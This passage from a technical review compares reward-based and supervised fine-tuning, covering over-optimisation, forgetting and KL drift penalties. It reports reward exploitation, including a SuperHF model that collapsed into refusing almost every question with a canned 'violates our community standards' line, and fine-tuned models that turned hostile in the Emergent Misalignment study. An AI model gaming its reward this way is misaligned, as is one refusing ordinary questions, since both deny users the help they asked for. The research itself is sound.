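More recent experiments keep a supervised loss but vary the source of the training images. Fan, Shen and colleagues used a reward-weighted loss to train flow matching models, which turn noise into images by following a learned direction of movement at each moment. The tasks included matching text prompts and generating images that compress well. Training on images from a fixed source was stable but could miss the best policy. When the model kept generating its own training images, its outputs lost their diversity.

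They prevented this by penalizing the Wasserstein-2 distance from the initial model. This distance depends on how far probability has to move between images, so a small change to an image counts as a small drift. They chose it because KL takes a lot of computation for flow matching models. A larger coefficient preserved more variety but reduced the reward somewhat. The supervised loss therefore needed a penalty once it was trained on fresh samples, which supports the part of the DPOK explanation about where the images come from.

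*Flow-GRPO* (2025) compares several ways of training the same kind of model with a reward. One uses an SFT loss on the highest-scoring image in each group, and another trains on all the images, weighted by reward. A third uses DPO, with the best image in the group as the preferred example and the worst as the rejected one. Each method has two versions, one with a fixed source of images and one that updates the source every 40 steps. RL with GRPO beat all of them. DPO with an updated source came second, ahead of DPO with a fixed source, but its training could collapse with a very low drift coefficient.

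*dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its DPO variant, trained on freshly generated images without a KL penalty, gained reward faster than RL at first, but its reward declined steadily after 700 steps. Because the learned reward itself fell, this was a breakdown in training rather than a case where the learned reward rises while the images get worse.

*Flow-DPPO* (2026) also gives some support to the finding that a penalty can help RL without sacrificing the reward. In a test on a model with 9 billion parameters, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 reduced early exploitation of secondary rewards, such as a score for predicted human preference. The final score on the main test of prompt-following rose, and none of the individual rewards ended lower. A penalty can do this when it stops an easy reward from dominating training before the policy has learned the harder task.

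### Filtered text and the need for a penalty

The same question arises for language models. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, set out to replace PPO with supervised training. Their method generates 16 responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest learned reward, takes one training step on it and moves on to the next prompt. A standard run repeats this 2,048 times, so the samples always come from a nearly current policy. The loss is

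KL(chosen outputs‖policy) + β × KL(initial‖policy)

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, apart from a constant. The second is a drift penalty that takes its two distributions in the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty.

They tested models based on LLaMA-7B. To detect exploitation, they checked whether a model had collapsed onto a single response. They compared the wording of pairs of responses to different prompts in the same test set, using METEOR, a score that normally measures how closely a machine translation matches a reference translation. The average score rises if a model answers different questions in similar words.

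Without a penalty (β = 0), SuperHF reached the highest reward, but its responses became very similar to one another. With β = 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the similarity between responses stayed almost the same as for the initial model. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one unpenalised model replied, "The content that you've shared violates our community standards". It gave this reply or a close variant to nearly every question in a set meant to provoke harmful answers, and to some harmless questions.

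The reward in these tests came from a second reward model trained on a different half of the human comparisons. It still gave its highest scores to the collapsed policy. Bai and colleagues had used a similar split to expose errors specific to one half of the data. Here the two reward models usually agreed, so the policy seems to have exploited a preference that both had learned, perhaps for refusals.

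Mukobi and colleagues also varied how often the model generated new samples. At one extreme, they updated the model after every prompt. At the other, they generated and filtered all the responses before training began. The average reward tended to fall as updates became less frequent. Fresh samples helped the supervised method raise the reward, but this also made it possible for the model to collapse.

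Their measure captures variety better than quality, and a penalty on KL(initial‖policy) protects variety directly. If training reached the minimum of the loss in each round, the policy would be

π(y) = ( chosen share of y + β × π₀(y) ) / (1 + β)

Every output would keep at least β/(1 + β) of its initial probability, or 26% at β = 0.35. But the formula doesn't keep new outputs rare. In the three-answer example, repeated best-of-16 selection with β = 0.35 ends with a policy that is still varied but produces 74% junk, 18% dull answers and 8% good ones.

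Other evidence suggests that the penalty did improve SuperHF's answers. When Mukobi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate responses for relevance, evasiveness, bias and attempts to please a reward model, the low values of β that raised the learned reward often led to worse ratings. A wide range of intermediate values did well. Starting from a model already trained with SFT on instructions also made β easier to choose, since more values gave both a high reward and varied responses.

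The team's comparison with PPO is less informative. Only 15% of their PPO runs raised the reward, compared with 85% for SuperHF, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. Removing the penalty from PPO lowered the average learned reward from −1.85 at the best coefficient to −2.86, and the team attributes this drop to unstable training. The supervised method gave the clearer example of reward exploitation in this study, partly because the RL runs often failed to optimise the reward.

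### Over-optimisation without a reward model or fresh samples

DPO removes two more suspects, because it trains no separate reward model and usually learns from a fixed dataset. It starts from the formula for the best penalised policy and solves it for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that is the same for every output to the prompt

Substituting this into the reward model's loss for comparisons produces a loss for the policy itself. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

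−log σ( β log( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) )

This loss already includes the drift penalty through β and π₀, so one might expect DPO to be as safe as ordinary supervised learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the dataset's own. As the trained models moved further from the initial model, their win rate first rose and then fell. When β allowed a lot of drift, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data and declined for the rest of that pass.

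The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to RL, d(α − β log d), also fit these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fit them about equally well. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant. Neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting preferences was a useful warning sign. Among models of the same size, higher accuracy was not clearly linked to better summaries.

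The cause can't be repeated selection, because the comparisons never changed. Rafailov and colleagues point instead to what the loss leaves undetermined. SFT asks the policy to make an example likely, which leaves less probability for everything else. DPO only asks it to raise the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Both can become rarer while some third output takes their place, as in this invented case:

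| Output | Initial probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Not in the data | 0.20 | 0.956 |

With β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10, which is a large improvement, but the SFT loss on the preferred output rises from 0.92 to 3.22. After training, the policy gives one output 96% of the time, and nobody ever judged that output.

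Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a small artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. They used SFT on the preferred sequence, then applied each of the three methods. The probability of both sequences fell, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data. But a falling probability for the preferred output isn't always a bad sign. In the summarisation experiments, the win rate improved at first as that probability fell, and declined only later.

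IPO over-optimised less than the other methods, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. Its loss is (m − 1)², where m is the difference inside σ in the DPO formula. This loss is lowest at m = 1 and rises as m grows beyond that, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as m grows. Having a fixed target for m makes drift easier to control, but it doesn't determine what happens to outputs outside the data.

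These results aren't a reason to avoid fresh samples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted to a 2026 conference, proves that RLHF and DPO have the same best policies under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward models and policies can represent the same preferences. It then tests how they differ in practice by changing only the data and keeping the loss and training settings the same. In the online version of DPO, a policy generates 25 summaries for each post, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new comparison. The reward model learned from the same human comparisons as ordinary DPO. The figures show how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones.

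| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the fixed comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, samples from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, samples from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

For the smaller model, a second pass through the fixed comparisons raised the win rate only to 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Each online run generated its samples once, before training on them, so the improvement came from a single round of selection. The true reward also peaked at one round in the three-answer example with reward weights.

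## What supervised fine-tuning loses when nothing holds it back

Drift from the initial model can do harm even when the policy isn't exploiting a reward. When researchers train the same model on the same task with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning (RL), SFT often moves it further from the initial model, and the SFT model usually forgets more. On the common explanation, SFT on demonstrations should be the safer method, because it has no learned reward to exploit and its loss already gives the policy a distribution to match.

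### Abilities that disappear

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured forgetting in 16 popular models from the Hugging Face site by comparing each with the model it started from. Half had been fine-tuned for mathematics and half for programming. The researchers also trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions. The table gives average scores.

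| Fine-tuned for | Test | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems (AIME 2024) | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| Mathematics | Obeying explicit instructions (IFEval) | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Programming | Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| Programming | Obeying explicit instructions (IFEval) | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Programming | Questions in a conversation about a text (CoQA) | 95.9% | 62.2% |
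| Nutrition | Noticing that a message is not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. A nutrition model sent the message "Hello, world!" replied with an amount of carbohydrate. A mathematics model solved a polynomial problem correctly but wrote a capital R, although the user had asked for only lowercase letters.

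Many of these losses affect how a model responds, and the knowledge behind the response may survive. They still make the model less useful, because one request often needs both the new skill and an old one. As a remedy, Tang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model's answer to the initial model, which then wrote the final reply. This kept most of the new skill (53.8% on the competition problems) and most of the old one (69.8% on instructions), but it requires running two models.

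Stopping SFT early doesn't necessarily prevent forgetting. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems and tested it during training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Over 5,000 steps, its mathematics accuracy rose from 48.1% to 62.4% and its science accuracy fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. The loss on held-out mathematics problems was lowest at step 1,000. By then, 14.6 points of the eventual 21.7-point drop in science accuracy had occurred, so stopping there would have avoided only a third of the drop.

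SFT can even make a model worse at variations of the task it was trained on. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues trained models on tasks that included a card game where the player combines cards to reach a target number, then changed the rules, for instance by counting jacks, queens and kings as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. SFT lowered performance under the changed rules, while RL raised it. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), Liang, Jin and colleagues add that the same contrast appeared when the inputs changed but the rules did not, even though the expert demonstrations were correct.

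Fine-tuning can also undo a model's good behavior. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In a control experiment, the code was the same but the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the effect disappeared.

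### The comparison in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under SFT and under RL when both methods reach the same performance on a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics questions, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator.

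The RL runs gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no drift penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, the researchers collected correct answers from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. For the robot, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

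Conservative training settings make a model forget less but also learn less, so comparing one RL run with one SFT run can be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on old tasks hardly changed under RL but fell under SFT. They fell most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones. SFT on larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions.

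To find out what determines forgetting, the team needed many more training runs than are practical with large models, so they designed a small task. The network takes a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on 500 of these pictures and 500 pictures of clothing. Then they fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how well it could still recognise clothes.

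For each method, they collected about 500 trained networks and checkpoints. They fitted a quadratic curve predicting forgetting from each of various measures of change, and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. They measured the KL divergences and total variation on the new task's inputs.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(initial‖policy) | 0.96 |
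| KL(policy‖initial) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

At a given KL divergence, RL and SFT caused about the same amount of forgetting. RL caused less forgetting because it reached the same accuracy with less divergence. In the language models the relationship was weaker, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

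The oracle experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation. If divergence determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its labels are close to the initial network's own answers. For each picture, the researchers calculated oracle labels, the distribution of correct answers nearest to the initial network's own. If the network already divides its answers to a picture of a 4 evenly among the five even digits, the oracle labels match that distribution exactly. One of the ordinary SFT datasets labelled every even digit 0, which is also correct but would move the policy in this example by ln 5 = 1.61 nats. SFT on the oracle labels retained more than RL did and achieved the best trade-off in the experiment. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with RL matched RL's trade-off.

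RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain its smaller divergence. It samples its training data from the current policy, and it pushes down the probability of wrong outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Method | Samples from the current policy | Pushes down wrong outputs | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
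| 1–0 REINFORCE | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

1–0 REINFORCE is SFT on the current policy's correct answers, with fresh samples at every step. SimPO trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside models. The results suggest that on-policy data is the reason old abilities survive, so an SFT loss can preserve them well if the training outputs come from the current model.

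### Disagreement about the cause

Lai, Zhao and colleagues also found in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they explained it differently. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model that handles images and text on seven tasks, one after another. With SFT, accuracy on each task ended an average of 10.4 points below its best, compared with 2.3 points with GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and rose slightly to 48.3% with GRPO. Using SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy to 33.2%.

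Their explanation is that GRPO updates the model selectively. If all the sampled outputs for a prompt are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the group's average score, so that prompt doesn't change the model. SFT pushes the model towards the demonstration whether the model has already mastered the question or is nowhere near able to answer it.

One result from Lai and colleagues fits this account poorly. When they removed the questions that the model never answered correctly, which they regard as a source of noise, forgetting under GRPO increased from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Their main comparison also has weaknesses. The learning rate was ten times higher for SFT than for RL. On questions about pathology images, SFT reached 62.2% and GRPO only 41.3%, so RL had learned less there. Not every RL method avoided forgetting either, since MMLU-Pro fell to 35.4% under ReMax, an alternative to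 GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they tried overlapping ranges of learning rates and compared models at equal new-task performance.

In *Retaining by Doing*, a third group (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data as *RL's Razor*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge, or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, plus mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points.

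| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

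Chen and colleagues tested Lai and colleagues' explanation by replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that they ran without GRPO's score adjustment. REINFORCE learned the new tasks less well than GRPO but forgot nearly as little. They also removed the drift penalty from GRPO, and the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Lai and colleagues found that removing the penalty barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks (59.5% against 60.0%). However, they had to restart unstable runs, and the unpenalised model did worse on one test that checks whether a model describes objects that aren't in an image.

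The rival explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. When a policy samples its own outputs and all of them earn the same reward, the average update is zero, even if the trainer subtracts no baseline from the rewards. The updates that would make each output more likely cancel out, because raising the probability of one output lowers the probability of others. Selective updating therefore comes largely from training on on-policy data. The updates from outside demonstrations don't cancel this way, so SFT keeps changing the model until it reproduces them.

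### Correct answers in an unfamiliar style

Demonstrations can cause forgetting even when they contain no errors. Liang and colleagues isolate this effect in a mathematical model where each answer has several wordings, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". The SFT teacher always gives the right answer but favours certain wordings, while RL rewards any wording of the right answer.

Suppose the teacher answers yes-or-no questions by always writing "yes" in the same way but varying the wording of "no". SFT then raises the score of that one "yes" phrase a great deal, but spreads the increase for "no" over several phrases. The parameters that produce these scores also respond to features of the prompt. If questions from before fine-tuning share those features, the "yes" phrase can outscore every way of saying "no", even where "no" is correct. The model then gives wrong answers to questions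 it used to get right because it has learned the teacher's habits of wording.

Liang and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, this causes errors on the old task during part of SFT, whereas RL keeps perfect accuracy. The proof uses a linear model that starts with no preference among wordings, so it shows a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how much forgetting in language models comes from style.

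Style can't be the whole cause, because SFT on a model's own outputs also causes forgetting. Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. The trained models forgot substantially more than RL models with similar gains, even though the dataset is ideal in theory because it follows the initial model's distribution over correct answers, as the oracle labels did. Khan and colleagues found the same in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its ARC-Challenge score fell from 80.5% to 51.8% after SFT on its own answers and to 42.7% after SFT on a stronger model's answers, but only to 80.2% after GRPO.

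A likely reason is that the model memorises the particular samples. Suppose the initial model wrote a 200-token answer and gave each token a probability of 0.8. The log probability of the whole answer was then 200 × ln 0.8 = −44.6. If SFT makes the model certain of that answer, the policy has moved by 44.6 nats on that prompt. Training repeatedly on a single sample can therefore move the policy far from the initial model, even when the sample comes from a distribution close to that model.

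Training on fresh samples avoids this forgetting, even if the samples aren't new at every step. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as with ordinary SFT.

Chen and colleagues also explain why RL might preserve old behaviour even though KL(policy‖initial) penalises lost behaviour only mildly. They represent old knowledge and the new task as two separate bell curves. If the policy is a single curve that must cover both, the SFT objective forgets slightly less. If the policy has one curve for old knowledge and another that can move, RL shifts the second and leaves the first almost untouched, while SFT takes probability from the first to cover the new task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that when SFT uses a mixture of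 old and new examples, the best policy keeps exactly the share of old behaviour that the data contain, which is none if the data are all new. Its favourable result for RL assumes a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, so it doesn't show that RL would preserve that behaviour without such a target.

### Why RL can both exploit rewards and stay close

RL moves a policy far from the initial model in the experiments on over-optimisation but only a short way in *RL's Razor*, because the rewards differ. A binary reward that correctly identifies success makes many policies equally good, and training needs to reach only one of them. A learned reward may have a single highest-scoring output, which can be far from anything the initial model usually produces.

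The three-answer example shows how large the difference can be. There the initial model gives the good answer 30% of the time and the junk answer 0.1%. Suppose that the good answer has two wordings, a common one at 27% and a rare one at 3%, and that a reliable checker awards 1 for either and 0 for everything else. For any policy q that always succeeds,

KL(q‖initial) = KL(q‖initial given success) − ln 0.3

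"Initial given success" means the initial model's distribution after discarding every wrong answer. This distribution is 90% common wording and 10% rare wording. The first term is zero if q matches it and positive otherwise, so it is the optimal policy nearest to the initial model, at a distance of −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats.

| Training without a penalty | Resulting policy | KL(policy‖initial) | True reward |
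|---|---|---|---|
| RL, reliable binary reward | Nearest optimum: 90% common wording, 10% rare | 1.20 | 1 |
| SFT, demonstrations in the common wording | Always the common wording | 1.31 | 1 |
| SFT, demonstrations in the rare wording | Always the rare wording | 3.51 | 1 |
| RL, faulty learned reward | Always junk | 6.91 | −2 |

Once the checker gives every output a 1, no output scores above the average, so RL stops changing the policy. With the learned reward, junk still scores higher than the good answer, so training continues until the policy produces only junk. How much SFT changes the policy falls between these two cases and depends entirely on which correct answers the demonstrators wrote.

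An incorrect binary reward may do little harm here. If the checker mistakenly accepted both junk and the good answer, the optimal policy nearest the initial model would give junk only 0.3% of the time, because junk would earn no more than the good answer. If the checker accepted only junk, RL would again move the policy 6.91 nats from the initial model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL reaches the nearest optimum if each update fully fits the successful samples and the set of possible policies has a convenient mathematical shape. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the second condition. Ordinary policy-gradient steps don't quite meet the first, because they reinforce an output in proportion to how often the policy produces it. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number per answer, and 90% of its correct answers use a common wording while 10% use a rare one. The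 common wording's number initially rises nine times as fast. By the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time, the rare wording makes up less than 1% of its correct answers. The policy's divergence from the initial model is still only about 1.2 nats, so a policy can stay close by this measure and lose much of its variety.

*RL's Razor* therefore limits the common explanation but doesn't refute it. SFT on demonstrations gives the policy no incentive to find a reward model's mistakes. But it also gives the policy no reason to choose the good solution closest to the initial model, whereas RL with a reliable binary reward tends to choose that solution even without a penalty.

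### From drift to lost performance

A mathematical bound connects drift to forgetting. Suppose that an old task gives each output a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer. When the policy changes, the average score can't change by more than the total variation between the old and new distributions, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some outputs to others. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation in terms of KL divergence, so

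change in average score ≤ √(KL/2)

A divergence of 0.02 nats can change accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, so a model that was right 80% of the time must still be right at least 70% of the time. Khan and colleagues state a looser bound, √(2 × KL), which would allow a change of 20 points.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. At 2 nats it allows a change of 100 points, which is no restriction. The divergence in the formula covers the whole output, so long answers can reach 2 nats quickly. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with many different settings and found that most stayed within 0.3 nats per token of their starting point. At 0.3 nats per token, a seven-token answer would exceed 2 nats.

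The bound also requires measuring the KL divergence on the old task's prompts. A nutrition model could stay within 0.02 nats of the initial model on every meal description and still answer greetings with carbohydrate counts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual RL penalty measures divergence only on the current task's prompts, so it can prevent forgetting only if the old prompts are similar enough to the new ones.

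Shenfeld and colleagues' finding differs from the bound because they predicted forgetting from the divergence on the new task's prompts. This is convenient because a developer has those prompts but can't list every old task. However, no theorem guarantees the connection, and the researchers say they can't yet explain why a large change on the new task disrupts old abilities. The connection is plausible because the old and new tasks share parameters. In the digit experiment, the training steps that caused the largest KL changes also tended to move the parameters in the direction that worsened clothing recognition.

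Later tests of the prediction have given mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that forgetting rose steadily with divergence on new-task prompts across several training methods. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, scores for safety and helpfulness fell as divergence grew, though less in larger models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the relationship didn't always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset, but on a set of biomedical questions, divergence often correlated negatively with losses in instruction following. Each of those correlations rests on only six data points, so they can't settle whether the prediction holds.

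Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a clearer exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training that model with RL and no penalty. The RL model retained more of its old abilities than the SFT model, even though its outputs on the old tasks had diverged more from the initial model's. To answer the science questions, the initial model had relied on certain attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. The RL model still relied on about 68% of those heads, compared with 52% for the SFT model.

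This is consistent with the bound, which sets only a maximum loss. A model can diverge a lot by rewording every answer and still be just as accurate. The experiment used a single model, and its RL run started from the SFT model instead of the initial one, so it isn't a direct replication of *RL's Razor*. But it shows that a smaller KL divergence doesn't always mean less forgetting, even when researchers measure the divergence on the old tasks.

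## Whether a drift penalty helps supervised fine-tuning

Forgetting in SFT often grows with drift, and in trials a strong enough drift penalty keeps more of a model's old behaviour. But developers usually apply the penalty to the same text the model is learning from, so it also limits learning. In the most direct comparison so far, lowering the learning rate worked better than the penalty on most tasks.

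### The penalised loss and its blended target

Let y be the demonstrated token at some position, and π(y) the probability that the policy gives it. With a penalty of strength λ, the loss at that position is

−log π(y) + λ × KL(π₀‖π)

where π₀ is the initial model. The KL divergence splits into two sums:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(v) log π₀(v) − Σ π₀(v) log π(v)

The first sum doesn't involve the policy, so it has no effect on training. Combining the second with the SFT loss gives

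−(1 + λ) × Σ r(v) log π(v)

where r is a blend of the initial model's distribution and the demonstrated token:

r = λ/(1 + λ) × initial distribution + 1/(1 + λ) × demonstrated token

The loss is lowest when the policy equals r, so training with the penalty is the same as ordinary SFT towards a softer target. *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states this result for each token. The penalty in SuperHF led to the same kind of blend for whole outputs.

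Suppose λ is 0.5 and the initial model gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.02. The target for that token is then 1/3 × 0.02 + 2/3 = 0.67, compared with 1 in plain SFT, and every other token keeps a third of its initial probability.

The penalty has no effect on the first training step, because the KL divergence is flat where the two models are identical. Its resistance grows as the policy learns. In a model with one adjustable number per token, plain SFT raises the demonstrated token's number at a rate of 1 − π(y). The penalty changes this to

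1 − π(y) − λ( π(y) − π₀(y) )

In the example, by the time the token's probability reaches 0.5, the rate is 0.26 instead of 0.50.

The penalty therefore works against what the demonstration teaches. This can be useful when the demonstration's choice of words is arbitrary. If it says "weight" where the initial model might equally have written "mass", eliminating "mass" gains nothing. But if the demonstration names a newly elected mayor, the penalty preserves probability on the wrong names. A model that samples ten such tokens in a row, each with a 0.67 probability of being correct, gets the whole sequence right only about 2% of the time.

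### How the order of the KL divergence matters

Some trials use KL(policy‖initial) instead, as RLHF does. The best policy is then no longer a simple blend. If p₀ is the initial probability of the demonstrated token, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives its new probability p:

log( p/(1 − p) ) − log( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) = 1/(λp)

The table compares the targets under the two orders.

| Initial probability | KL(initial‖policy), λ = 0.1 | KL(policy‖initial), λ = 0.1 | KL(initial‖policy), λ = 0.5 | KL(policy‖initial), λ = 0.5 |
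|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| One in a million | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

With a KL(initial‖policy) penalty, the token's target probability is always at least 1/(1 + λ), however unlikely the token was before training. A KL(policy‖initial) penalty, the usual choice in RLHF, has little effect on tokens that were reasonably likely under the initial model, but it strongly limits increases in the probability of tokens that were very unlikely. It is therefore particularly unsuitable for teaching a model something it would never have written.

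### Trials with a penalty on the training text

The clearest evidence that a penalty preserves old behaviour comes from Elcock, Shen and colleagues' *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics or programming problems, using KL(policy‖initial) as the penalty. They then tested behaviour unrelated to those tasks, such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, avoiding stereotypes and following instructions. The tests gave 112 comparisons with the initial model across both models and both tasks.

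| λ | Average size of change | Clearly changed | Clearly within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 |

The remaining comparisons were too uncertain to classify. The strongest penalty roughly halved the average change, while the weakest made little difference.

A drift penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point whether fine-tuning has improved its behaviour or worsened it, so less change doesn't always mean better behaviour. In Elcock and colleagues' broader comparison of plain SFT with RL, which covered four models, SFT improved 28 of 60 alignment measures and worsened 30. They give no mathematics or programming scores for the penalised models, so we can't tell from their trial how much new skill the penalty kept the models from gaining.

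Li and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 records of an AI agent working on software problems, with KL(initial‖policy) as the drift penalty. They tested the new skill on 89 software repairs from SWE-bench Lite, counting a repair as solved if any of up to three attempts succeeded. Three other tests covered graduate-level science, programming, and tool use over several turns, and the last column averages their success rates.

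| Training | Drift per token (nats) | Repairs solved | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0 | 54 | 60.6% |
| Plain SFT | 0.0732 | 59 | 52.4% |
| SFT with λ = 0.1 | 0.0431 | 57 | 51.6% |
| SFT with λ = 1.86 | 0.0057 | 50 | 62.6% |
| PG-SFT | 0.0080 | 59 | 60.7% |

With λ = 0.1, drift fell by 41% but the model forgot as much as before. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty doesn't reliably preserve old abilities. That seems too broad, because λ = 0.1 puts only 9% of the target's weight on the initial model. They also tried a blend with 65% of the weight on the initial model, equivalent to λ = 1.86. It kept the average on the other tests above its initial level, although the science score fell from 151 to 140 correct answers out of 198. But it failed to teach the model to repair software. Each method had only one training run, and a difference of a few repairs out of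 89 could be due to chance.

PG-SFT, the team's own method, varies the strength of the penalty from turn to turn. Before training, the frozen initial model scores each turn of the agent's record twice, the second time with a hint that reveals the action the agent is about to take. If the hint raises the average probability of the demonstrated tokens from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to 1, so the demonstration and the initial model each get a weight of 0.5 in the blended target. When the hint closes little of the gap, the demonstration gets a lower weight, because the turn probably contains habits of wording that the model doesn't need to copy.

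PG-SFT is thus still a drift penalty, and often a strong one. The median weight on the demonstration was 0.244, which corresponds to λ = 3.1, while a tenth of turns had weights above 0.607, or λ below 0.65. On a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, PG-SFT solved 27 repairs, plain SFT solved 31, and the initial model solved 18. Their tool-use scores were 110, 48 and 102 out of 200, respectively. The fixed penalty with λ = 0.1 solved only 16 repairs on this model, but that run had 32 training steps instead of 156, which could explain the result.

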